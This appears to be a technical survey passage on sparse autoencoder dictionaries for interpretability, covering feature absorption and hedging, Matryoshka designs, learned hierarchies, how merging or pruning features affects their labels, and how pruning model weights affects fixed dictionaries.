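| Result for the general feature | Inactive on some inputs that fit its label | Direction contains parts of other concepts |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how much the old decoder directions had changed along the new ones. They subtracted the change expected along random directions and compared the result with that of a copy trained for the same time without new features. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present in the largest dictionary, which had 65,536.

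In one test, researchers added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Its label would have stayed the same, but part of what it used to add to the activation now came from another feature. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore change old features even when they keep their numbers and labels.

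As a dictionary grows, absorption gets worse and hedging becomes less severe, so no dictionary size avoids both. A large dictionary for a language model probably has both problems, because it has specific features for common concepts and none for many rare ones.

### When features can stay separate

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. It analyses plain dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, where the optimiser chooses each feature's value freely for every input instead of computing it with an encoder.

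The main condition is easiest to follow for two features. Take the inputs on which feature 1 is inactive, and rescale the values of feature 2 on them:

s = (value − average value) / average value

Here the average is over all inputs, so s is −1 whenever feature 2 is inactive and positive when it is more active than average. If θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest s among those inputs.

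Let feature 1 be "animal" and feature 2 be "dog". Whenever "animal" is inactive, "dog" is too, so s is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so both features have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a general feature and a separate specific one that is active only when the general one is. If the two concepts are independent, feature 2 is sometimes active when feature 1 isn't. If feature 2 is active at strength 1 on 5% of inputs, s ranges from −1 to 19, and any angle is allowed.

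Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition. Splitting replaces "dog" with breeds that don't occur together. Absorption replaces "animal" with "animal, except dog", which is never active at the same time as "dog". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others".

A similar condition, derived from the same objective, leads to hedging, which mixes concepts that have no feature of their own into other features. If the dictionary has a "dog" feature but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction has to include part of the labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular.

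In theory, with unlimited features, splitting can continue until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. When two features are active on one input, a single feature pointing exactly at that input would give a lower loss, as the joint direction did for dogs. An optimal dictionary therefore need not include features for the general concepts or their usual subtypes.

In a published SAE for GPT-2, about 14 million pairs of features satisfied the condition on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. This is weak support, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and a single input where "dog" is active without "animal" can satisfy it. The same features violated the condition on code and on French and German text. One feature responded to islands and beaches in web text but to nested indentation in code, where it was active only when a more general spacing feature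 was also active. A label based on web text would be wrong on code, even though the model and the dictionary were unchanged.

### A test with a known answer

The true features of a real model are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether training finds the optimal dictionary. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the mathematical question of when an optimal dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges concepts that occur together. A related research agenda specifies an experiment with synthetic data, and Plascencia (2026) ran part of it in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*.

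The data contain 256 concepts, each a random direction in a 64-dimensional space. Most concepts are present on one input in 32, so up to about eight are present at a time. In some settings, the experimenter pairs concepts so that one never occurs without the other. The SAE uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. It *recovers* the dictionary if every true direction has its own learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.95. It *merges* two concepts if a learned direction is almost exactly a positive mixture of their directions and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each.

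Plascencia first trained 200 SAEs, 20 for each of ten combinations of pairing, penalty and dictionary size. None recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merge. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but only 0.42% of the true directions had a match. For a typical true direction, the closest learned one had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.7. The best of 256 random directions would reach roughly 0.34, so training did better than chance but did not recover the concepts. On each input, the share of features that were active was also 10 to 28 times the share of concepts present.

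Training one group of 20 SAEs for twice as long raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. A faster and more common training procedure then made it practical to train 3,300 more SAEs, covering all 165 planned combinations. Again, none recovered all 256 concepts or produced a merge, although a third of them had only 128 features and so could not have recovered every concept. The best combination matched 4.6% of the true directions.

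The agenda proves that the optimal dictionary for two concepts merges them if one never occurs without the other. The trained SAEs did not do this even when every concept belonged to such a pair, so trained SAEs need not resemble the theoretical optimum. They may still have reached the optimum of their own training objective, because the proof allows freely chosen feature values and covers only two concepts. The encoder, the number of concepts or the course of training could each explain the difference.

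The results also don't show that hierarchies are harmless, because the SAEs failed to find the directions even when no concepts were paired, which left hardly any clean features for a hierarchy to distort. The strict definitions exclude some mixtures too. A "dog" direction that has absorbed 0.4 of "animal" has a cosine of 0.93 with the true "dog" direction, so it counts as neither recovered nor merged. A direction that mixes three or more concepts in similar amounts doesn't count as a merge either. "No merge" here means that few learned directions were simple enough to describe as a mixture of two concepts, which is worse for labels than an ordinary merge.

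The result may depend on the setup. Plascencia used one set of true directions and a plain L1 design, without later SAEs' fixes for shrunken feature values and dead features. In the toy model of absorption, four perpendicular directions had plenty of room in 50 dimensions, and an SAE recovered them perfectly when they were independent. Language models lie somewhere between these cases, but nobody knows exactly where.

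### Matryoshka dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The first might contain features 1 to 128, the next features 1 to 512, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "animal" but not "dog". If "animal" is inactive on dogs, this dictionary rebuilds none of a + d, and its squared error is 2. If "animal" is active, the error is 1. Absorption would still reduce the sparsity penalty, but the extra error outweighs that reduction unless the penalty is large. In a toy test from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE absorbed the general concepts and a Matryoshka SAE of the same size did not.

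*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises results for Gemma 2 2B from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. They need more computation because they rebuild each activation several times, and they don't guarantee that the same features reappear in another training run.

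A less obvious drawback is hedging, which happens because the inner dictionaries are small. An inner dictionary with a single feature for both "animal" and "dog" is in the same situation that tilted the direction by 13°. *HiPACE* (2026) faces the same problem in theory. Its argument that Matryoshka training preserves a general direction has to assume that the first feature lines up with the general concept, because the average activation also contains the specific concepts.

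Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder weights, and hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to cancel the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in training. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested dictionaries and trained ten SAEs for each weighting. Multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards kept absorption low and beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, on predicting concepts from a few features, and on one test of removing a single concept. A second removal test, which should measure much the same thing, gave better results with higher inner weights, and they couldn't fully explain why. They also showed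 that a single weight cannot always balance the two effects for every feature.

### Whether learned hierarchies are meaningful

Keeping a general feature active is useful only if the features form a sensible hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested this for six SAE designs on image models. For most designs, they treated feature A as feature B's general concept if A was usually active when B was. They judged a feature more specific if the images that activated it were more alike. The table gives results for four designs on the image model CLIP.

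| SAE design | Features in the hierarchy | Features at depth 3 or more | Are specific features really more specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Usually |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 | About as often as by chance |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | Clearly so only between the top two levels |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | Almost never |

The nested-sparsity design varies how many features may be active instead of how many the dictionary contains. It was the only design with a substantial hierarchy of more than two levels. One of its hierarchies had "birds" at the top, chickens below that, and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. It also placed angels among the birds. Another hierarchy grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool".

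The H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy in which each general feature has a small SAE of specific features under it. General and specific features are therefore consistently active together, but the specific features were often more abstract than the general ones or had no clear meaning. So a fixed structure can make a dictionary look orderly even when the relations between its labels are wrong.

The sixth design, matching pursuit, picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced it for hierarchical concepts. On CLIP, the method for detecting hierarchy found none among matching pursuit's features. This result partly reflects the detection method, which can find a hierarchy only through features that are active together, and similar features rarely were.

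Grandien and colleagues also found that when a general and a specific feature were both active, the general one tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. They call this soft absorption. Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed soft absorption. A monitor that raises an alarm when the general feature passes a threshold could miss the clearest example of a subtype, as if the feature were inactive, because that example may activate it too weakly. These results come from images, and the measures of specificity don't use human judgments, so the details may not hold for language.

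### Adding an adjective

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether features for a noun such as "shovel" stay active when the text describes a yellow shovel. For 200 nouns, they compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" with versions that had one to five adjectives before the noun, and recorded which features were active on the noun.

Typically, 20–60% of the features active on the plain noun were inactive when the sentence included adjectives. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. The pattern was broadly similar across models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

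Absorption, where a feature for "yellow shovel" or "old tool" replaces a more general one, is unlikely to be the main cause. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in earlier layers for the same sentence. The SAE reads only one layer at a time, and the model may have already used that information before that layer.

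About 80% of these previously active features had a match close to zero on the noun, and only a few had a strongly negative one. Bolik and colleagues conclude that most of the features had faded rather than been suppressed. This doesn't rule out absorption, because the match for "animal" in the dog example is also exactly zero.

Some of the losses may be correct. A feature for "the first word after an article" should become inactive when an adjective comes between the article and the noun. The lost features also had slightly worse labels on average, so some may have had no clear connection to the noun. Still, a label such as "garden tools", if tested only on plain nouns, may fail on ordinary descriptions of the same objects. A small change of wording can switch off many features, which is another reason to compare them on fixed reference inputs.

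## Deliberate merging and pruning of features

People also merge and delete features on purpose, usually because a dictionary has more features than they can read or store. To merge features, an engineer has to decide which ones belong together, when the merged feature is active, what it adds to the activation, and what to call it.

### Reasons to merge

The clearest reason to merge features is duplication, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines as several features encoding the same or similar concepts. Two features with the same encoder weights and bias are always active together and at the same value, so one feature whose decoder direction is the sum of theirs gives exactly the same reconstruction. But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that training already discourages such pairs, because merging them lowers the sparsity penalty.

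More often, a large dictionary has split a concept that people would rather see as one feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even though the model may mainly use the general category. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes features that play the same grammatical role in different languages. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature is active on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French translation. If the dictionary has a matching feature for the French phrase, merging the two would make the label "living room" more accurate.

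Merging features can repair absorption. In the earlier example, the feature labeled "animal" missed dogs. Adding its encoder weights to those of the "dog" feature gives a feature that is active on all animals, so the label "animal" becomes accurate. The dictionary then has no separate feature for dogs, which is fine for anyone who only wants to find animals. In real dictionaries, the missing cases are scattered over many features, so an engineer would have to find and merge all of those features.

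### Choosing candidates

The quickest way to find candidates is to list pairs of features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. Engineers can also compare the contexts that activate each feature, as Cao and colleagues do, or look for larger groups. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clusters decoder directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.

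Two features with high decoder cosine similarity may not be active on the same inputs. Zhang and Wang examined such pairs and found that in 21.5% of them, the two features were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly at positions where the other was also active.

One such pair comes from a TopK dictionary for Pythia 160M. One feature is active on "the", and the other mainly on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, which is above the usual threshold for a match, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In a sample of text, the article feature was active on 316 tokens and the possessive feature on 57, but both were active on only 7.

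Near-duplicates are also most common among the features that account for the largest share of total activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Near-duplicate pairs in the top quarter also had less similar encoders, with a mean cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 in the rest of the dictionary. Merging every pair with a decoder cosine above 0.7 would therefore affect the most heavily used features most, and would often combine features that activate on different inputs.

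### When the merged feature is active

Under ReLU, a feature is active when its encoder row and bias give a positive match with the activation. There are three simple ways to combine the matches of two features:

| Matches of the two features | Larger of the two | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and −3 | 2 | inactive | inactive |
| −1 and −1 | inactive | inactive | inactive |

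Taking the larger of the two features' matches makes the merged feature active wherever either feature was. This requires keeping both encoder rows, so it saves memory only in the decoder.

Adding the two rows and the two biases gives an ordinary feature with a single row. It is active wherever both features were and inactive wherever neither was. Where only one was active, whether the merged feature is active depends on how negative the other's match is. Features for concepts that exclude each other may have strongly negative matches on each other's inputs, and the merged feature can then miss many inputs that fit either label. Summing encoders can therefore lower recall, which could not happen in the merge of features 412 and 977.

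Averaging the rows and biases gives a feature that is active on the same inputs as the summed one, but at half the value. Under ReLU, doubling the decoder direction makes up for this. Under TopK, the lower value may also mean that the feature is no longer among the k largest.

### Why reconstruction barely changes

Suppose two features have unit decoder directions d₁ and d₂ with cosine similarity c. They are active equally often but never together, and each has strength z whenever it is active. An engineer replaces both directions with their mean, m = (d₁ + d₂)/2, and the merged feature is active at strength z wherever either original feature was.

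On an input that used to activate the first feature, the dictionary now adds zm instead of zd₁. The squared difference is

z²‖d₁ − m‖² = z²‖d₁ − d₂‖²/4 = z²(1 − c)/2

because ‖d₁ − d₂‖² = 2 − 2c. The result is the same for the second feature. The original contribution had a squared length, or energy, of z², so the merge loses a share (1 − c)/2 of the energy that the two features carried. This is 15% for c = 0.7 and 50% for perpendicular directions. No other single vector would lose less on average.

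Even a large share of a rare feature's energy is a tiny share of the total. Suppose 100 equally strong, perpendicular features are active on each token, and the two features together are active on 2,000 tokens per million, so they carry 0.002% of the total energy. Merging them loses about 3 millionths of the total if c = 0.7 and 10 millionths if they are perpendicular, while deleting both loses 20 millionths. All three losses are too small to show in a rounded reconstruction score. To see the damage, one has to measure the error only on tokens where the original features were active.

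Even that average can mislead if one feature is more common than the other. Suppose the second feature is active nine times as often as the first, as feature 977 was compared with feature 412. The mean that minimises the error is then 0.1d₁ + 0.9d₂. At c = 0.7, the average loss is only 5.4% of the pair's energy, which looks better than 15%, but the common feature loses 0.6% of its energy while the rare one loses 49%. Amplifying the merged feature will mostly have the same effect as amplifying the common feature did.

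### Choosing a label

If an engineer merged the pair of features in Pythia 160M into one that was active wherever either had been, the merged feature would be active on 366 tokens. Even if the old labels were always right, "definite article" would fit about 86% of those tokens and "possessive" about 16%.

The effects of the two features were much more alike. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was active, and measured the score of one fixed next word. The score rose by an average of 0.56 for one direction and 0.61 for the other, and the overall changes to the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Merging this pair would probably do little harm to someone who steers the model, but it would be a mistake for someone who monitors possessives.

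Writing a new label is safer, but the usual method bases it on the strongest examples. If one of the original features tends to have higher values, it may supply all of these examples, and the new label may describe only that feature. Testing the label may not reveal the problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up 0.01% of tokens. A label that mentions only Socrates can get a perfect score on a random sample of text, because the sample probably mentions neither.

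They propose a test that avoids this. A language model is given the label and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high part of the feature's activation range, and ranks the passages by activation. In a check with 80 synthetic features, each had a correct label and a wrong one that reversed the order of middle and high activations. The correct label scored better than the wrong one for all 80 features on the ranking test, for 67 on a test based on predicting binned activation values, and for at most 22 on tests based only on whether the feature is active.

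### Pruning features

Deleting a feature from a ReLU dictionary does not change the other features' labels or which inputs activate them. The reconstruction loses only the deleted feature's contribution.

Deleting a feature from a TopK dictionary can make other features active on more inputs. Suppose k is 2 and four features have values of 5, 4, 3 and 1 on a token, so only the first two are active. Deleting the feature at 5 makes the feature at 3 active. A deletion never makes another feature inactive, because removing one feature never lowers another's rank. It activates at most one new feature on each token where the deleted feature was active, so deleting a feature that was active on 200 tokens causes at most 200 new activations. If most of these go to a feature that was active on only 50 tokens, that feature's label may no longer fit.

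Merging features in a TopK dictionary can also make other features inactive. Suppose k is 2 and four features have values of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. If an engineer merges the last two and adds their values, the merged feature has a value of 4 and displaces the feature at 2.5, which was not part of the merge. Taking the larger value instead of the sum prevents this.

Shi and colleagues point out that TopK assigns the same number of active features to every example, even if some have more structure than others. BatchTopK sets a total for a whole batch. If this total still applies when people read the features, deleting a feature that was active in one text can activate a different feature in another text in the same batch.

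Retraining the smaller dictionary ends the guarantee for ReLU features too. Training will adjust the remaining features to make up for the missing one, and hedging may mix part of the deleted concept into features correlated with it.

One can also prune features from a classifier that uses the dictionary, without changing the dictionary itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tried this on three tasks and found that it helped on two. On the third, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, the classifier seemed to need more features. Where pruning helped, the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost when the test examples differed from the training data.

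### Merging features into topics

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) merge features to summarise large collections of documents. Their SAE takes one vector per document and has 3,072 features, but a person may want only 50 topics.

They fit a word profile for each feature, which gives the probability of each word when the feature is active and leaves out words that are common everywhere. They then represent the feature by the weighted average of its words' vectors, using only the words that make up the top 90% of the profile. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts these averages into as many groups as the user wants. Each group becomes a merged topic, whose profile is the average of its members' profiles, weighted by how active each feature is overall.

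This weighting favours common features. If one member is nine times as active as another, its words receive nine tenths of the weight. When a language model then names the topic from its top twenty words, the name may not reflect the rarer feature at all.

The procedure merges features that have similar word profiles. Girrbach and Akata test the resulting topics, but not each merge separately. They gave a language model five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and asked it to find the intruder. It succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, averaged over five text collections, where guessing would give 17%. The best of eight other topic models scored 45% and 32%.

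The higher score for 50 topics does not show that larger merges preserve meaning better, because with fewer topics the intruder probably comes from a more distant subject and is easier to spot. A coherent list of words is also weak evidence that the topic fits every document that activates one of its features. Girrbach and Akata tested this fit more directly by having a language model judge whether active and inactive topics were relevant to a document. They conclude that the topics do fit their documents.

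They treat features as themes in the data rather than controls for steering a model, so they don't test effects. They leave the SAE unchanged, which lets a reader who doubts a topic look up the features behind it.

### Grouping nodes in circuit graphs

Ameisen and colleagues draw boxes around similar features in a circuit graph. These boxes are also merges that people can undo. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how researchers usually form such groups. They inspect what activates each feature, group features that seem to play similar roles, and refine the groups by trial and error. This takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt.

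The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes and groups features for 3 to 61 cents per graph. A language model describes each feature from five activating passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges groups that are equivalent, either in general or for the given prompt. On a prompt about Dallas, for example, it may put the states around Texas in one group and keep Texas separate. That group's label suits only that prompt, since a question about Oklahoma would need different groups.

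The researchers compared the automatic groups with hand-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the group's one member from ten feature descriptions. In a separate test, it had to use the group's description to pick the five activating passages from ten.

| Groups | Features per group | Correct feature chosen | Correct passages chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
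| Hand-made | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The test with passages is the fairer comparison because the pipeline formed its groups from feature descriptions. On that test, the automatic groups were about as good as the hand-made ones. The score for groups of 26 features is less impressive than it looks because the wrong options came from features left outside every group. Once the pipeline has grouped most of the related features, those left over are probably easier to rule out.

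Text-based scores can also miss important distinctions. When the researchers applied the pipeline to arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure already known to be there.

Grouping by text may also combine features that have opposite effects. For example, a feature that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it could be active on the same passages. *ADAG* (2026) therefore compares features by both what influences them and what they influence. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. If two features have a similarity of 0.9 in what influences them and 0 in what they influence, the harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45.

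Intervention is a more direct test. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", suppressing the group for the intermediate step, Texas, made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made it more likely. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* suppresses the features named after one entity, amplifies those named after another, and compares the result with the same intervention on features chosen only for their influence. Without this control, a group could pass the test just because it contains influential features.

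People can also steer a whole group of features in the graph viewer described in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. If steering has the effect people would expect from the group's name, that supports the name for the group as a whole, but a few strong features can produce the effect even if others don't belong in the group.

### Merging concepts to improve a model's answers

*Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chaudhry, 2026) merges concepts primarily to make a model more accurate, with readability secondary. The method adds a library of concepts to the language model Mistral 7B, whose weights stay fixed. Each concept is a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional activation space. An active concept amplifies the part of the activation that lies in its subspace.

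To merge two concepts, the method applies a singular value decomposition to their 32 directions combined and keeps the 16 resulting directions that capture the most of them. As with two decoder directions, the fraction lost is (1 − cos θ)/2, here averaged over the 16 angles θ₁ to θ₁₆ between the subspaces. If the subspaces are perpendicular, the merge loses half, and which half survives is arbitrary because every direction captures the same amount. Training also penalises overlap between concepts, which pushes them towards this worst case.

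The method accepts a merge if

L(merged) − L(separate) < λ(Ω₁ + Ω₂ − Ω₁₂)

Here L is the loss on the task, Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the description lengths of the two concepts, Ω₁₂ is that of the merged concept, and λ is a constant. Description length measures how complex a concept is and how far its activity is from being rare. One concept usually takes less to describe than two, so the right-hand side is usually positive. The rule as written therefore also allows merges that make performance slightly worse, although Chaudhry presents it as requiring better performance.

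Neither side of the rule depends on whether the inputs that activate the merged concept have anything in common. But removing the merges lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 23.1% on ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) and from 47.4% to 42.7% on MATH (competition problems).

The final library had 47 concepts, including merged ones with interpretations such as "reflect-and-recolor." Merged concepts were active on 8.7 kinds of task on average, compared with 4.3 for the simplest concepts. Chaudhry takes this to confirm that merging produces more general abstractions. However, a concept that is active wherever either of two others is active will usually cover more kinds of task than they do, even if the combination is meaningless. Accuracy and reuse also don't show whether "reflect-and-recolor" is the right name.

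The method also deletes rarely active concepts. This makes sense for improving average accuracy, but it would be a poor rule for a monitor, where a rarely active feature for lying to the user may be the most important one.

### Prototypes and concept symbols

Engineers have merged and pruned the units of interpretable architectures for longer. ProtoPNet, a prototype network from 2019, deletes a prototype if the training patches most similar to it come mostly from other classes, which tends to remove prototypes that show background. ProtoPShare (2021) also merges prototypes, including those of different classes, if they respond similarly across the training images, rather than comparing only their stored vectors. But a merged prototype illustrated by a single photograph can mislead in the same way as an old label. For example, a prototype shown as a patch from a cardinal may now also count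 as evidence for another red bird.

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that lets users explicitly merge and delete learned symbols. The system learns to describe objects in images by clustering their encodings and giving each cluster a symbol. A new object receives the symbol of the closest stored example. To merge two symbols, a user relabels one symbol's stored examples with the other symbol. The merged symbol then covers exactly the objects that either covered before, and no other symbol is affected.

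Deleting a symbol removes its stored examples, so objects that were closest to them receive the symbol of the closest remaining example. The remaining symbols therefore cover more objects, much as in a TopK dictionary. If deletion would leave only one useful symbol for an attribute, every object would get the same description, so the system instead gives all the deleted symbols one shared symbol.

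The researchers tested these edits on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. A single misread object can make a puzzle unsolvable. With ten example pictures per digit, the unedited system solved about half the puzzles. GPT-4 then looked at examples of each symbol and suggested edits. Its edits helped when there were few examples per digit but hurt when there were more, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed or merged too much.

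The rule for using its descriptions was also permissive. It merged two symbols if all their examples shared any property, so a symbol for red cubes could merge with one for blue cubes because both were cubes. A simulated human substantially improved the results by deleting symbols that were unimportant for recognising the objects' properties. The simulated human never merged symbols, so the improvement is evidence only for careful deletion.

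A smaller experiment tested merging based on simulated human feedback. The system had split position into many symbols, and merging them into "left" and "right" let a classifier recover which half of the image an object was in. Deciding what to merge was easy because the target concepts were clear in advance.

### Pruning the concepts in a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, deleting a concept doesn't change the others if their predictors stay fixed, but the final classifier may need retraining without it. An experiment with Neural Concept Binder shows why someone might delete a concept. In the training images, all large cubes of one class were gray, and a classifier that read the learned symbols learned to rely on the colour. It scored 99% on similar images but 79% on images where the cubes could have any colour. Setting the symbols for gray to zero and retraining the classifier reduced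 the problem more than penalising the classifier for relying on them.

This edit removes a misleading clue without changing what "cube" or "large" means. If the engineer also retrains the part of the network that predicts the concepts, those meanings may change. Information about colour may return through the unit for another concept, even though that unit keeps its old name.

### Recording a merge explicitly

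Sometimes people redefine a model's categories, and the model must then be updated to match. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) studies image classifiers whose categories split or merge, for example when "husky" and "malamute" become "Northern dog". Its system, SemReWrite, records the change in a graph with typed links such as "is a" and "part of", and places merged concepts under a common parent. It then uses the new descriptions and a few newly labeled images to change the classifier mainly where the definitions have changed.

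They prove that unlabeled images alone cannot reveal such a change. If the same kinds of images arrive before and after the change, they contain no information about which definitions apply. An explicit record of the merge therefore adds information that nobody can reconstruct later from the images.

Replacing only the text descriptions of the categories was not enough either. On merges, it raised the old classifier's score under the new definitions from 69.1% to 76.8%, while SemReWrite reached 89.4% with four labeled images per changed concept. The comparison omits the simplest solution for a merge, keeping the old categories inside the classifier and translating both to the new name. That might have worked well, since the new category is just the two old ones together.

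Lamaakal and colleagues also report accuracy separately for images whose correct label changed and images whose label stayed the same. Retraining the whole model raised accuracy on the changed images from 51.6% to 84.7% but lowered it on the unchanged images from 94.2% to 80.1%. SemReWrite scored 88.9% on the changed images and 93.4% on the unchanged ones. Removing its graph lowered the combined score for both groups only slightly, from 91.1 to 89.0.

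## Compressing the model beneath a fixed dictionary

Pruning a model's weights does not change the label or intension of feature 412, but the feature may then activate on different tokens or affect the output differently.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that developers often compress a model after others have analysed it and trained SAEs on it. Training new SAEs for every compressed version is expensive, so people have a strong incentive to keep the old features and their labels.

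### Pruning as a shift in activations

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x_in by a matrix of weights W. Pruning changes the matrix to W + ΔW, where ΔW cancels the weights that become zero, and the layer's output shifts by δ = ΔW x_in. Gupte and colleagues call the average squared length of this shift the *perturbation energy*:

ε² = E‖ΔW x_in‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

The matrix Σ contains the average product of every pair of inputs. Its diagonal entries measure how large each input usually is, and the other entries measure how the inputs vary together.

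The energy limits how much worse the SAE's reconstruction can get. Let E be the SAE's average squared error on the original model and E′ its error on the pruned one. If the SAE's output never moves more than L times as far as its input, then

√E′ ≤ √E + (1 + L)ε

The 1 accounts for the change in the activation that the SAE has to reconstruct, and the L for the change in the SAE's output.

Three common pruning methods differ in how closely they approximate the energy when choosing which weights to remove. *Magnitude pruning* removes the smallest weights, regardless of their inputs. *Wanda* multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. *SparseGPT* also accounts for how the inputs vary together, so it comes closest to minimising the energy.

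If a unit has a weight of 0.3 on an input of typical size 10 and a weight of 0.5 on an input of typical size 1, magnitude pruning removes the first weight and shifts the unit's output by about 3. Wanda removes the second and shifts the output by about 0.5, so the squared error is 36 times smaller. But Wanda scores each weight separately, so its scores can be misleading when inputs vary together. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, and removing both weights changes nothing.

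The bound does not apply to the Gemma dictionaries in the main experiments, which use JumpReLU. It assumes that a small shift in the activation causes only a small shift in the SAE's output. This is true for ReLU, but a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 5 jumps from 0 to 5 when its match crosses the threshold, so no finite L exists.

The bound also covers only the total reconstruction error. The shift affects whether a feature is active on a token only if it moves the feature's match across the threshold, and for a rare feature a few such crossings are enough to make the label inaccurate. Suppose feature 412 stays active on its 200 tokens after pruning but also becomes active on one in a thousand of the other tokens in the million-token reference text. It is then active on about 1,200 tokens, and its precision falls from 90% to 15%. Perturbation energy is an average over all tokens and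 all directions, so this kind of damage barely changes it.

### Two tests of what the features can do

Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with each method and applied the unchanged dictionaries at all 26 layers. One of their scores, output fidelity, measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, from 0 (no better than erasing the activations) to 1.

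Two other scores measure the effect of setting features to zero. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure for both in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) tests whether zeroing a few features can remove a misleading clue. Experimenters train a linear probe to recognise people's professions from the model's activations on short biographies, but they include only male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to rely partly on gender, so it does badly on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses. The experimenters then zero the k features most closely tied to gender and test the same probe again:

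SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

The best accuracy is that of a probe trained to recognise the profession without the misleading clue. If zeroing the features raises accuracy from 65% to 72% and that probe reaches 90%, SCR is 0.28.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether an intervention is selective. Experimenters train one probe for each of several classes, such as product categories, and zero the k features most tied to one class. The TPP score is the targeted probes' average drop in accuracy minus the other probes' average drop. A score of 0.045 means that the targeted probes lost, on average, 4.5 percentage points more accuracy than the others.

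With k = 10, the averages over all layers of Gemma 2 2B were:

| Score | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output fidelity | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Explained variance | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| SCR | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| TPP | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

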